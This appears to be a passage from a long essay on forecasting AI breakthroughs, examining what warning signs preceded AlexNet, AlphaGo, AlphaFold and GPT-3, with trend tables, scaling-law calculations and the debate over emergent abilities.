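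The European Union funded a more systematic attempt, the iKnow project, whose researchers set out to map wild cards and weak signals that had stayed off what the project called the "policy radar". They described 44 possible futures, according to *Preparing for the unknown*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research information service. The article's examples are a severe flood in Europe and the loss of the internet, so it is unclear how much the project covered AI. The project's *iKnow ERA Toolkit* (2011) applied the results to Europe's research priorities a year before the contest. Neural networks fitted the project's aim well, since hardly any policy-makers were following them, but a better method for labelling photographs is much harder to imagine than a flood or an internet failure.

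Dates would at least have made such lists testable. IFTF's *Future of science and technology workshop 5* records an expert session where participants put a year on each breakthrough or shock they proposed. One participant expected mass transit to collapse in 2010. It didn't, so that prediction can be counted as a false alarm.

### How AlexNet won the 2012 contest

The contest used ImageNet, a database of labelled photographs that researchers released in 2009. Each team received about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle, and wrote a program to label new photographs. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and the organisers counted an error only if all five were wrong.

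Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the network now called AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. This was still far from human performance. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives an error rate of 5.1% for the better of the human annotators.

The leading teams of 2010 and 2011 had hand-designed the features their programs looked for, such as particular arrangements of edges, while AlexNet learned its own features. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. The network's first layer slides small filters across this grid, and each filter responds to a simple pattern. Each of the next four layers combines the previous layer's responses into more complicated patterns. Three final layers turn the result into a score for each of the 1,000 categories.

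The filters begin as random numbers, so the first guesses are useless. The training program compares each guess with the correct label, works out how every number in the network contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. AlexNet's training went through the whole set of photographs about 90 times.

The network's several layers let it build complicated patterns out of simple ones, but they also gave it about 60 million numbers to adjust. A network of that size can memorise a small collection of photographs and then fail on new ones. The large dataset made memorising much harder. The team enlarged it further with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and used a technique called dropout, which switches off half the units in some layers at random during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them.

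Training on this scale takes a vast amount of arithmetic, mostly the same simple operations repeated on different numbers. Manufacturers had designed graphics processors to do this for video games. With two of them, training took five to six days. On a processor 20 times slower, one run would have taken three to four months, and the team needed many runs to find a design that worked.

A large network would have memorised a small dataset, and training on a large dataset would have been impractical without fast processors. Researchers had used networks of this general type since the late 1980s, but only by 2012 were the datasets big enough and the processors fast enough to train large ones well.

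### Did the result break the trend?

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of AI progress, looked at this in *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*. It used an error rate of 16.4%, which AlexNet achieved when trained only on the contest's own photographs. The 15.3% figure came from an entry that had also trained on extra ImageNet photographs.

AI Impacts asked how many years of progress at the earlier rate the 2012 result represented. The answer depends on the scale used to measure error. Cutting errors from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%, although both are one percentage point, so AI Impacts also used the logarithm and the reciprocal of the error rate. The calculation below uses the best error rates from 2010 and 2011, which were 28.2% and 25.8%.

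| Scale | Gain, 2010 to 2011 | Gain, 2011 to 2012 | Second gain ÷ first | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, in percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 3 |
| Logarithm (base 2) of 1 ÷ error rate | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4 |
| 1 ÷ error rate | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 6 |

The last column shows AI Impacts' figures, which are rounded after subtracting the one year of progress expected anyway. None reaches ten years, the size of break the group was looking for.

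The "trend" is weak evidence because it consists of two points. If the 2011 winner had reached 23.2% instead of 25.8%, the same AlexNet result would have been less than half a year ahead of trend, measured in percentage points. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005, but its scores came from a different, smaller set of photographs.

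On the simplest scale, the 2012 gain was still about four times the previous year's, which makes it a capability jump. It can't also count as a surprise, because nobody appears to have recorded a probability or an expected score beforehand.

Trend extrapolation would have predicted the 2012 result badly. Extending the line from the winning error rates of 2010 and 2011 gives about 23.4% for 2012, which is seven points above AlexNet's error rate and nearly three points below the runner-up's 26.2%. The runner-up did slightly worse than the 2011 winner because the older approach had stalled. The National Research Council's committee had listed this kind of plateau as a sign of coming disruption, but the scores that revealed it were published together with AlexNet's, too late to serve as a warning.

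### The signs available by mid-2012

The contest's own scores gave no warning, but results elsewhere did.

| Date | Sign | Who could easily see it |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | The chip maker Nvidia released tools for running general calculations on its graphics processors | Programmers and readers of the computing press |
| June 2009 | Researchers presented ImageNet at a computer-vision conference | Computer-vision researchers |
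| June 2009 | A group at Stanford reported training networks up to 70 times faster on graphics processors | Machine-learning researchers |
| 2010 | Dan Ciresan's group in Switzerland set a record for reading handwritten digits, with large networks and graphics processors | Neural-network researchers |
| August 2011 | Ciresan's group won a traffic-sign contest with 99.46% correct, against 98.84% for people | Anyone who looked up the results |
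| August 2011 | Microsoft researchers used a deep network to cut errors in transcribing phone calls from 27.4% of words to 18.5% | Speech researchers and technology companies |
| June 2012 | Google researchers trained a network that learned to detect cats from unlabelled video images | Newspaper readers |
| July 2012 | The Toronto group posted a paper with a record score on the 2010 ImageNet photographs | Anyone who followed new machine-learning papers |

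The most direct signal was the July 2012 paper, in which Hinton, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and two colleagues reported an error rate of 42.4% with a single guess per photograph, against 45.7% for the best earlier method. A reader would have learned three months ahead that a neural network could now beat hand-designed features on ImageNet. But the improvement was only 3.3 points, so the reader could not have predicted the size of the coming result from the paper.

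A table like this is easy to compile once the outcome is known, and researchers had reasons at the time to discount most of its entries. Neural networks had raised hopes before and lost favour in the 1990s. The handwritten digits came in ten classes and the traffic signs in 43, while ImageNet had 1,000 categories of cluttered photographs. Hand-designed features had also won ImageNet twice in a row, so in early 2012 a computer-vision researcher could reasonably have expected them to win again.

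The large gains that one method was making in several unrelated tasks are harder to discount. Specialists were badly placed to notice them, since a speech researcher had no particular reason to follow work on traffic signs. *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?* (Hiltunen, 2006) distinguishes sudden events from overlooked gradual ones, and in this case the distinction depends on which fields the observer followed. AlexNet came with almost no warning for someone who watched only ImageNet, but it continued a run of about three years of gains across digits, signs and speech.

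Counting words might have helped a little. "Neural network" was an old and common term, so it would probably have appeared as well known on Yoon's maps. "Deep learning" was rarer and had been spreading since about 2006, so it could have appeared among the weak signals, along with many terms that never became important.

### What it would have taken to catch it

The official scanners mostly failed at Ansoff's first filter. They consulted eminent experts and watched products, funding and policy, while the evidence was in contest tables and conference papers. With a few days' work a year, someone could have compiled each year's best scores from public contests in image, speech and handwriting recognition. The method behind each winning score would have been the useful information, because the scores for any one task revealed little.

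The scanners also needed someone who could interpret that column. The National Research Council committee had already noted that many existing lists of disruptive technologies came from Western, English-speaking experts, most of them over 40. It wanted younger researchers involved because they were more likely to create the next disruption. It also suggested looking for wild cards in workshop discussions and technical blogs. The committee observed that a technology need not be new to be disruptive, and may only have to cross a threshold in price or performance. Neural networks on cheap gaming hardware fitted that description closely. The committee published this advice on how to search two years before the contest, but did not instruct scanners to look at machine learning.

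With the table and a suitable reader, a scanner could have written this item in August 2011, after the traffic-sign and speech results: "Within two years, a neural network trained on graphics processors will win a major contest for recognising ordinary photographs." The item would have scored well for naming and specificity, with a lead time of 14 months. Its false-alarm score is less certain, because a rule that flagged any method with wins in several fields would also have flagged older techniques, such as support vector machines, that were doing well at the time but had no comparable jump ahead of them.

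Such an item would have justified only a small commitment, such as checking the ImageNet results each autumn and asking a few researchers outside the winning groups whether they expected the method to work on larger problems. To see why photographs mattered, the scanners would still have had to connect a contest that looked academic with the "massive advance in AI" that the intelligence analysts had mentioned in 2008 but not pursued.

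## Go and protein structure, 2014 to 2020: surprises in fields with regular contests

A scanner would have had to compile contest scores from several fields to anticipate AlexNet. Specialists in the board game Go and in predicting the shapes of proteins already kept and published such records, yet both fields still produced results years before people expected them. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, built the winning programs in both fields.

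### What people expected of computer Go in 2014

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives the number of legal moves per turn as about 250, compared with 35 in chess. Judging who is ahead is also harder in Go. A chess program can get a fair estimate by adding up the values of the remaining pieces, but counting stones is a poor guide in Go.

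From about 2005, programmers avoided this problem with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays the game to its end many thousands of times, choosing random moves for both sides, and counts the wins. In an example from *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), random games that begin with move A end in a win 73% of the time, against 54% for move B, so A looks better. The program then devotes more of its simulated games to the promising moves.

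The method brought rapid gains at first, then slower ones. The program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a head start of four stones. Schaeffer and colleagues took this to be the level of a very strong amateur. They expected programs to match the best players eventually but gave no date. Their article came out in July 2014, almost two years after AlexNet, and did not mention deep neural networks.

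In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* that a program might beat a top professional without a head start in about ten years. *Wired*'s reporter had been covering the UEC Cup. American Go E-Journal's *Wired Magazine on “The Mystery of Go”* (2014) describes the cup as a computer Go tournament held each March, in which the two finalists earn matches against a strong human player.

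Coulom's estimate is enough to count the later result as a surprise, but other people expected it sooner. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and projected that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was only about a year off. Progress then slowed, so the same calculation in 2014 would probably have given a later date. The computer scientist Michael Bowling reportedly thought in early 2015 that it would take five years at most, but a strict tester can't count this because the account dates from after DeepMind announced its first win.

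### The two papers of December 2014

In December 2014 two groups independently reported training deep neural networks of the same general type as AlexNet to predict the moves of expert Go players. A Go position is a grid, much like a photograph, and *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) cited the gains in image recognition as a reason to try.

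*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, 2014), from the University of Edinburgh, describes an eight-layer network trained in about four days on a single graphics card. The network predicted 44.4% of the moves in one collection of games, compared with about 41% for the best earlier method. Although it looked no moves ahead, it won 85% to 91% of its games against GNU Go, an older program that did search. It won 12% to 14% against Fuego, which used Monte Carlo tree search.

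Maddison and colleagues trained networks of different sizes. The larger one predicted 55% of expert moves, about as many as a strong amateur who tried the same task.

| Layers | Filters per layer | Expert moves predicted | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 37.5% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 128 | 48.0% | 61.8% |
| 6 | 128 | 51.2% | 84.4% |
| 10 | 128 | 54.5% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 128 | 55.2% | 97.2% |

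Larger networks predicted moves better, and a few points of accuracy made a large difference to playing strength. Both groups thought even larger networks would do better. Clark and Storkey called building such a network into a full Go program the "most obvious next step" and thought the combination might surpass existing programs. Maddison and colleagues had already tried a simple version, which beat their network alone in 87% of games.

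The names on the second paper were a sign too. Two of the researchers worked at DeepMind, and a third, Ilya Sutskever of Google, had helped build AlexNet. A reader could have inferred that a wealthy company was interested in Go, though not how much it would spend.

Scepticism was still reasonable at the end of 2014. Fuego and a similar program, Pachi, beat the larger network in almost nine games out of ten when run at stronger settings, and both programs were well below professional level.

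### How AlphaGo worked

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined a network that proposed moves, another that evaluated positions, and a tree search that used both. Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer "policy network" on about 30 million positions from games between people, until it predicted 57% of the moves. They then trained a copy of this network by having it play earlier versions of itself and adjusting it to make winning moves more likely. After this training, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

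The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games. This failed because consecutive positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games. The team then generated 30 million new games with its policy networks and took one position from each.

During play, the search builds a tree of possible continuations. At each position in the tree it follows the move with the highest value of:

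Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the search's earlier tries of a move, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of earlier tries. As an invented example, let u equal P / (1 + N). Move A has a Q of 0.52, a P of 0.40 and 99 earlier tries, so its Q + u is 0.524. Move B has a Q of 0.48, a P of 0.20 and one earlier try, so its Q + u is 0.58. The search tries B next, despite A's better average, because it has tried B only once.

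When the search reaches a new position, it averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often. The search worked better with the original policy network than with the stronger copy, presumably because people consider a wider range of good moves.

AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, from 5 to 9 October 2015 and won all five formal games and three of five faster, informal games. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016, almost 16 weeks after the match, which was played "behind closed doors". In March AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, losing only the fourth game (Wikipedia, *Computer Go*).

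Outsiders had some warning of this second match. In the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), published a day after the announcement, one expert thought it "quite likely that superhuman Go play is within reach". Lee said he was confident of winning.

### How far AlphaGo exceeded the trend

Silver and colleagues compared programs on the Elo scale, a rating system in which a player with a 230-point lead wins about 79% of games. In Go, that lead is roughly one amateur grade. Fan Hui was rated 2908.

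| Program | Ordinary processors | Graphics processors | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

AlphaGo on one machine with eight graphics processors was therefore about four grades ahead of Crazy Stone, and the version on many machines about five. Match results from 1997 in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* put the leading program at about 6 kyu, which is 11 grades below Crazy Stone's 6 dan in 2015. Measured against that rate of 11 grades in 18 years, a rough guide, AlphaGo was about seven years ahead of the trend on one machine and almost nine on many.

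Both figures fall just short of the ten-year threshold in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but they depend heavily on the baseline. Programs had improved quickly after 2005 and slowly just before 2014, so the figures would be lower with the fast period as the baseline and higher with the slow one. Commentators in early 2016 put the lead at anywhere from a few years to at least a decade.

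Sempere notes in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* that AI Impacts had called Go progress, adjusted for hardware, a particularly important case to check. By April 2020, AI Impacts had still not completed a case study of Go. Progress looks slower in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, where Grace (2020) found that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play.

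Hardware accounts for much of the lead in ratings. AlphaGo with one graphics processor was 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone. Seven more graphics processors added 709 points and the move to many machines added 250, so about four-fifths of the final lead came with extra hardware. (The one-processor rating comes from games at two seconds per move instead of five, so the split is approximate.)

But the hardware helped only because AlphaGo had networks to run on it. When the team switched off both networks, the program's rating fell to 1457, well below Crazy Stone's. Silver and colleagues did not run Crazy Stone on a comparable cluster, so their figures don't show how much the older method would have gained from the extra hardware.

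Extra hardware also had diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 280 graphics processors, 35 times as many, added only 278 points. From these results, srconstantin (2017) concluded in *Performance Trends in AI* that exponential growth in hardware gave at best linear growth in ratings. But the rate depends on the program. *ELF OpenGo* (2019) reports a gain of about 200 points per doubling of search during play for a later open version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. Even a scanner who knew DeepMind's budget could not have worked out AlphaGo's strength from it.

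The public trend also reflected what small teams could do with cheap machines. A computer Go event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, according to computer-go.info, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people and more than a thousand processors. Other teams were also improving their programs with neural networks. At Facebook, one or two researchers improved theirs by two or three grades within a few months, and by January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan. Programs would probably have risen above the old trend without DeepMind, though more slowly.

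Spending on this scale soon became normal in AI. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) cites an OpenAI estimate that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo, took 300,000 times as much computation as AlexNet.

### How CASP tests protein predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1994, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested every two years how well computer programs can predict protein shapes.

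The organisers collect structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Competitors receive only the amino acid sequence and submit a predicted shape, which independent assessors compare with the measurement. Because the answers are secret, nobody can tune a program to them.

The main accuracy score is the global distance test. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and find what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40, 60, 80 and 100 scores 70. Above 90, according to IUCr's *DeepMind and CASP14*, the remaining differences are about the same size as the errors and natural variation in the experiments.

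In 2016 the best score on the hardest targets, proteins unlike any with a known structure, was about 40. DeepMind entered for the first time in 2018 with AlphaFold and raised the best score to about 58. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a Harvard biologist who also competed, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that DeepMind had put "a comfortable distance" between itself and the second-place group.

Senior, Evans and colleagues explain in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* that the system used a neural network to predict the distances between pairs of amino acids. It then looked for a shape that fitted those distances. Much of the evidence for these distances came from evolution. If two positions in a chain tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close together in the folded shape.

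In 2020, AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 across all targets and about 87 on the hardest ones. It scored above 90 on roughly two-thirds of the proteins. Blopig, a blog by protein researchers, called its accuracy astounding.

### Whether the 2018 result gave two years' warning

Two articles extrapolated future progress from the first AlphaFold. On 21 December 2018, the blogger automatic-ally (2018) calculated in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* that AlphaFold's gain was 1.8 times the usual one, and that two more gains of that size would raise the score to about 100. In July 2019, KDnuggets' *A Summary of DeepMind’s Protein Folding Upset at CASP13* (2019) estimated that reliable prediction was about four years away at the new pace. The table projects scores from 58 at both the old and the new pace, using the hardest targets throughout.

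| Pace | Points gained per contest | Score in 2020 | First contest with a score of 87 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual pace before AlphaFold | 10 | 68 | 2024 |
| AlphaFold's pace in 2018 | 18 | 76 | 2022 |
| What happened | 29 | 87 | 2020 |

AlphaFold 2 was therefore only a modest surprise for people who had noticed the change of pace. They would have been wrong by one contest, and people who stayed with the old trend by two. Neither writer gave a probability, and both made their dates conditional on continued progress.

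Specialists also had good reasons for caution. *AlphaFold*, an assessment by the team behind the protein-folding game Foldit, described the problem as "still far from" solved, because the AlphaFold program often struggled with proteins that had few known relatives. One competitor argued that the official ranking favoured new methods, since it rewarded good models that differed from everyone else's. A gain in one contest is also weak evidence for a new trend, since the next gain could easily have been smaller.

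The 2018 result was still a usable warning. It showed which capability and which laboratory to watch, anyone could check the score, and the next contest had a fixed date. A drug company or research funder could have justified a small commitment, such as assigning two or three people to plan for accurate predictions in 2020 or 2022. If predictions had not become accurate by then, it would have lost little.

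AlQuraishi thought drug companies had neglected the subject despite their strong interest in it. Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 “What just happened?”* (2018) quotes his complaint that their basic research groups "focus myopically on target-driven research". If he was right, the failure was probably at the surveillance or power filter, since these companies employed many people who could have understood the results.

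### What scanners could have known

Nobody appears to have systematically checked official and commercial scans from 2014 to 2019 for mentions of Go or protein structure, so their coverage of either is uncertain. The 2016 conservation scan's item on artificial superintelligence was too broad to count as a warning of either result. The public evidence that scanners could have found is easier to establish.

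| Date | Development | When outsiders could learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Networks predict up to 55% of expert Go moves | At once |
| 2014 to 2015 | DeepMind builds AlphaGo with a large team and many processors | January 2016 |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo beats Fan Hui | January 2016 |
| December 2018 | AlphaFold wins at CASP by a wide margin | At once |
| 2019 to 2020 | DeepMind develops AlphaFold 2 | Late 2020 |

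For Go, scanners needed to read the two papers of December 2014 and ask what would happen if a large company pursued the idea. Game specialists reportedly agreed at a meeting around that time that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. A scanner could have written in January 2015 that, within two years, a program combining a deep neural network with tree search would beat a professional without a head start. That forecast would have come nine months before the Fan Hui match and a year before the public heard of it.

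The yearly tournaments would not have provided this warning, because DeepMind did not enter AlphaGo in them. Outsiders also can't tell whether progress inside the company was sudden. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises the question of how many versions a laboratory tries before it publishes one. A long series of small internal improvements would look like a single jump to outsiders.

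For proteins, reading the CASP results every two years would have been enough, because DeepMind did enter. But the gap between contests meant that outsiders saw no score for AlphaFold 2, a new design that produced the positions of atoms directly, until it was nearly finished. Blopig noted that at the 2020 meeting they still didn't know in detail how it worked. A public test every six months might have revealed part of the improvement earlier, if DeepMind had taken part.

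Regular contests also make forecasts easier to check and, probably, better. When Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, reviewed his own AI forecasts, he found them most accurate in areas he knew well or where he could extrapolate from numbers. They were worse where he had relied on a few optimistic experts or a general sense that a subject was "hot". A scanner who follows contests should therefore record the hardware and team size as well as the winning scores and methods, and revisit the forecast when a much richer competitor enters. To test that rule fairly, one would need to count the contests that large laboratories entered without a comparable result.

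## Language models, 2017 to 2022: the signs before GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Language models are programs that predict text, and from 2017 researchers could estimate how much a larger model's predictions would improve before anyone built it. For a scanner, this looks more useful than the contests available to follow in Go and protein prediction. GPT-3 and ChatGPT still surprised people. In May 2020 the laboratory OpenAI described GPT-3, which could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, and this changed what people thought a model could do. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which reached a million users within five days. The surprise was mainly how many people wanted it, since it ran on a model much like one that developers had been using for months.

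### How language models learn

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. Pretraining compares these estimates with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, much as AlexNet's training did. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the token that comes next in it.

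Most language models since 2018 have been transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets a token draw information from the earlier tokens most relevant to it. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the list for "it" can draw on the list for "trophy". Computers can process all the tokens in a training passage at once, which suits graphics processors and makes very large models practical.

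In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern explains why learning to predict text might teach a model other skills. A model first learns which letters are common, which cuts its error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Learning to spell brings it down to 3 or 4. The skills it learns after that are more impressive but reduce the error less. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she", instead of guessing, would reduce it by less than 0.02 bits per character. The average error can therefore barely change when a model gains a skill that any reader would notice.

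### What the scaling laws predicted

In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, which reported experiments at the Chinese company Baidu that used roughly 50 years of graphics-processor time. They trained networks on increasing shares of the available data in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four fields the error fell along a power law, a curve on which each doubling of the data cuts the error by the same percentage. Better designs lowered the curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore recommended more data and computing as a lower-risk complement to the search for new designs, which they said often depends on "unreliable epiphany".

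Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the curve for transformers at OpenAI. Their measure of error, the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a 5% chance has a loss of 3.0. If the model and its data grow in suitable proportion to the computing budget C, then:

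L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

C₀ is a constant. Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or about 0.89, a fall of 11%. The table starts from an invented model with a loss of 3.00.

| Computing | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 10 | 2.67 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 2.38 | 9.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 12.0% |

Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing. Kaplan and colleagues note that the curve must eventually flatten, because no model can predict text perfectly. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor, L∞, to the formula L(C) = L∞ + A × C^−α, so that only the part of the loss above L∞ shrinks as computing, C, increases.

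In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction with GPT-3. They extended the curve by two more orders of magnitude and found at most a slight departure from it, so GPT-3 was not a capability jump on the broadest measure available.

### Who took the signs seriously

| Date | Sign | Who treated it as important | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | Baidu's scaling results | The researchers themselves | Unclear |
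| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier model | Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which soon built larger models | Critics of OpenAI's approach |
| January 2020 | The scaling law for transformers | OpenAI's GPT-3 team | Researchers who thought the gains were fading |
| May 2020 | The GPT-3 paper | Gwern and a few other enthusiasts | Most researchers, by Gwern's account |
| From 2020 | Gwern's essay on scaling | Readers who already favoured scaling | Sceptics who answered it |
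| Early 2022 | Models trained to follow instructions | Research groups at OpenAI and Google | Most people outside the field |

Praise for the Baidu paper is easy to find, but it dates from 2020 or later, so it is weak evidence of what people thought in 2017.

GPT-2 fits Ansoff's idea of a weak signal well because it could do many tasks that nobody had trained it to do, though it did them badly. Its developers had filtered out most text that was not in English, yet it could translate a little between English and French after training on only 10 megabytes of French. It also answered 4% of the questions in a general knowledge test correctly, without any training for that test. A scanner who ranked systems by performance would have dropped GPT-2, since specialised programs did far better.

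Model size was another public sign. The largest transformer language models grew from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or roughly tenfold every nine months. GPT-3, with 175 billion, came about six months ahead of that pace. Gwern had expected closer to 100 billion and had thought the scaling curve was starting to bend.

Brown and colleagues quote a paper from early 2020 which argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". It cited LAMBADA, a test in which a model supplies the last word of a passage. A recent doubling in model size had raised the best score by only 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, a model ten times larger than the 17-billion-parameter record holder would have gained about 5 points and reached 73%.

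GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, close to that projection. When the testers put several fill-in-the-blank examples before each question, it scored 86.4%. A version with only 2.7 billion parameters also beat the old record in this format, while the smallest version scored almost 20 points lower than it had without examples. Much of the gain came from a new way of using models, which only helped models above a certain size. Extending the trend in earlier scores would have missed this gain, because those scores came from the old way of using models.

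Few people seem to have changed their minds immediately. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern recalls the consensus as "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". The blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* responded to the enthusiasts and predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. By late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody had published another model of the same kind with more than 17 billion parameters.

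Gwern argued that Google and DeepMind had the money and staff to build a model like GPT-3 but did not believe in scaling enough to try. DeepMind had already used about half as much computing on AlphaGo Zero as OpenAI used on GPT-3, which supports his point about money. If he was right about their beliefs, the mentality filter blocked the signal. However, Gwern himself favoured scaling. He has also revised his essay since 2020, so a strict test would use an archived copy.

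The evidence doesn't establish that GPT-3 was a surprise in the strict sense, because Gwern knew of nobody who had predicted its abilities quantitatively, and the sceptics gave neither probabilities nor dates. It supports only the weaker conclusion that informed people had wrongly written that this approach was reaching its limits.

### Smooth error and abrupt abilities

In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, another AI company, explained why the scaling laws had been so little help. Overall loss falls smoothly as models get larger, but particular abilities can appear abruptly. They compared this to weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season.

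GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit addition problems right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula relating loss to model size, which has an exponent of 0.076, the increase from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters should have lowered the loss by only about 18%. Someone watching the loss would have seen a modest, expected improvement while accuracy at addition jumped.

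Other abilities followed a similar pattern. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

In a comment on *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Gwern suggested how a model's overall loss could fall smoothly even if individual skills improve suddenly. The loss averages over hundreds or thousands of skills, so if each improves at a different model size, the sudden changes can average out. Forecasters can then predict the loss well without knowing which skill will improve next.

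Ganguli and colleagues also raised a problem that better curves can't solve. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability may stay unknown until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Scanners can't track test scores for an ability that nobody has thought to test.

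### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, and listed dozens of cases. One was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and a broadly similar design, later scored above chance, showing that more scale was enough without a new design.

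*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that the jumps came mostly from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits, the model gets each one right with probability p, and mistakes are independent. An all-or-nothing score counts the answer only if all ten digits are right, so the expected score is p¹⁰. The table shows five invented models, each larger than the last.

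| Model | Digits right | Average wrong digits per answer | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |

Each model makes one fewer mistake per answer than the one before, but on the all-or-nothing score the first three look useless and the last looks like a breakthrough. A sixth model that got 99% of digits right would score 90%.

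Small tests make improvement even harder to see. On 100 questions, model A has a 91% chance of getting none right and model B a 55% chance. On 10,000 questions, A would get about 10 right and B about 60, so the improvement would be visible. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic questions for the GPT-3 family, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that two all-or-nothing scores accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests.

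Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact-match scoring can hide gradual gains. They thought this was only part of the explanation, because abilities also seemed to emerge on classification tasks, where an answer can't be partly right. Quanta Magazine reported similar reservations from other scientists.

The addition figures suggest that both sides had a point. If the answer is treated as three independent digits, a score below 1% means that the model gets fewer than 22% of digits right, while 8% corresponds to 43% and 80% to 93%. The rise is much less abrupt than the raw scores suggest, but digit accuracy still at least doubles between 6 and 13 billion parameters. (The calculation is rough, since GPT-3 does not process numbers digit by digit and some sums have four.)

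The all-or-nothing score is also the one that matters to many users. For example, a bank transfer with nine of ten account digits right goes to the wrong person. Partial credit helps forecasters because it can show progress before a tool works.

### What later research found

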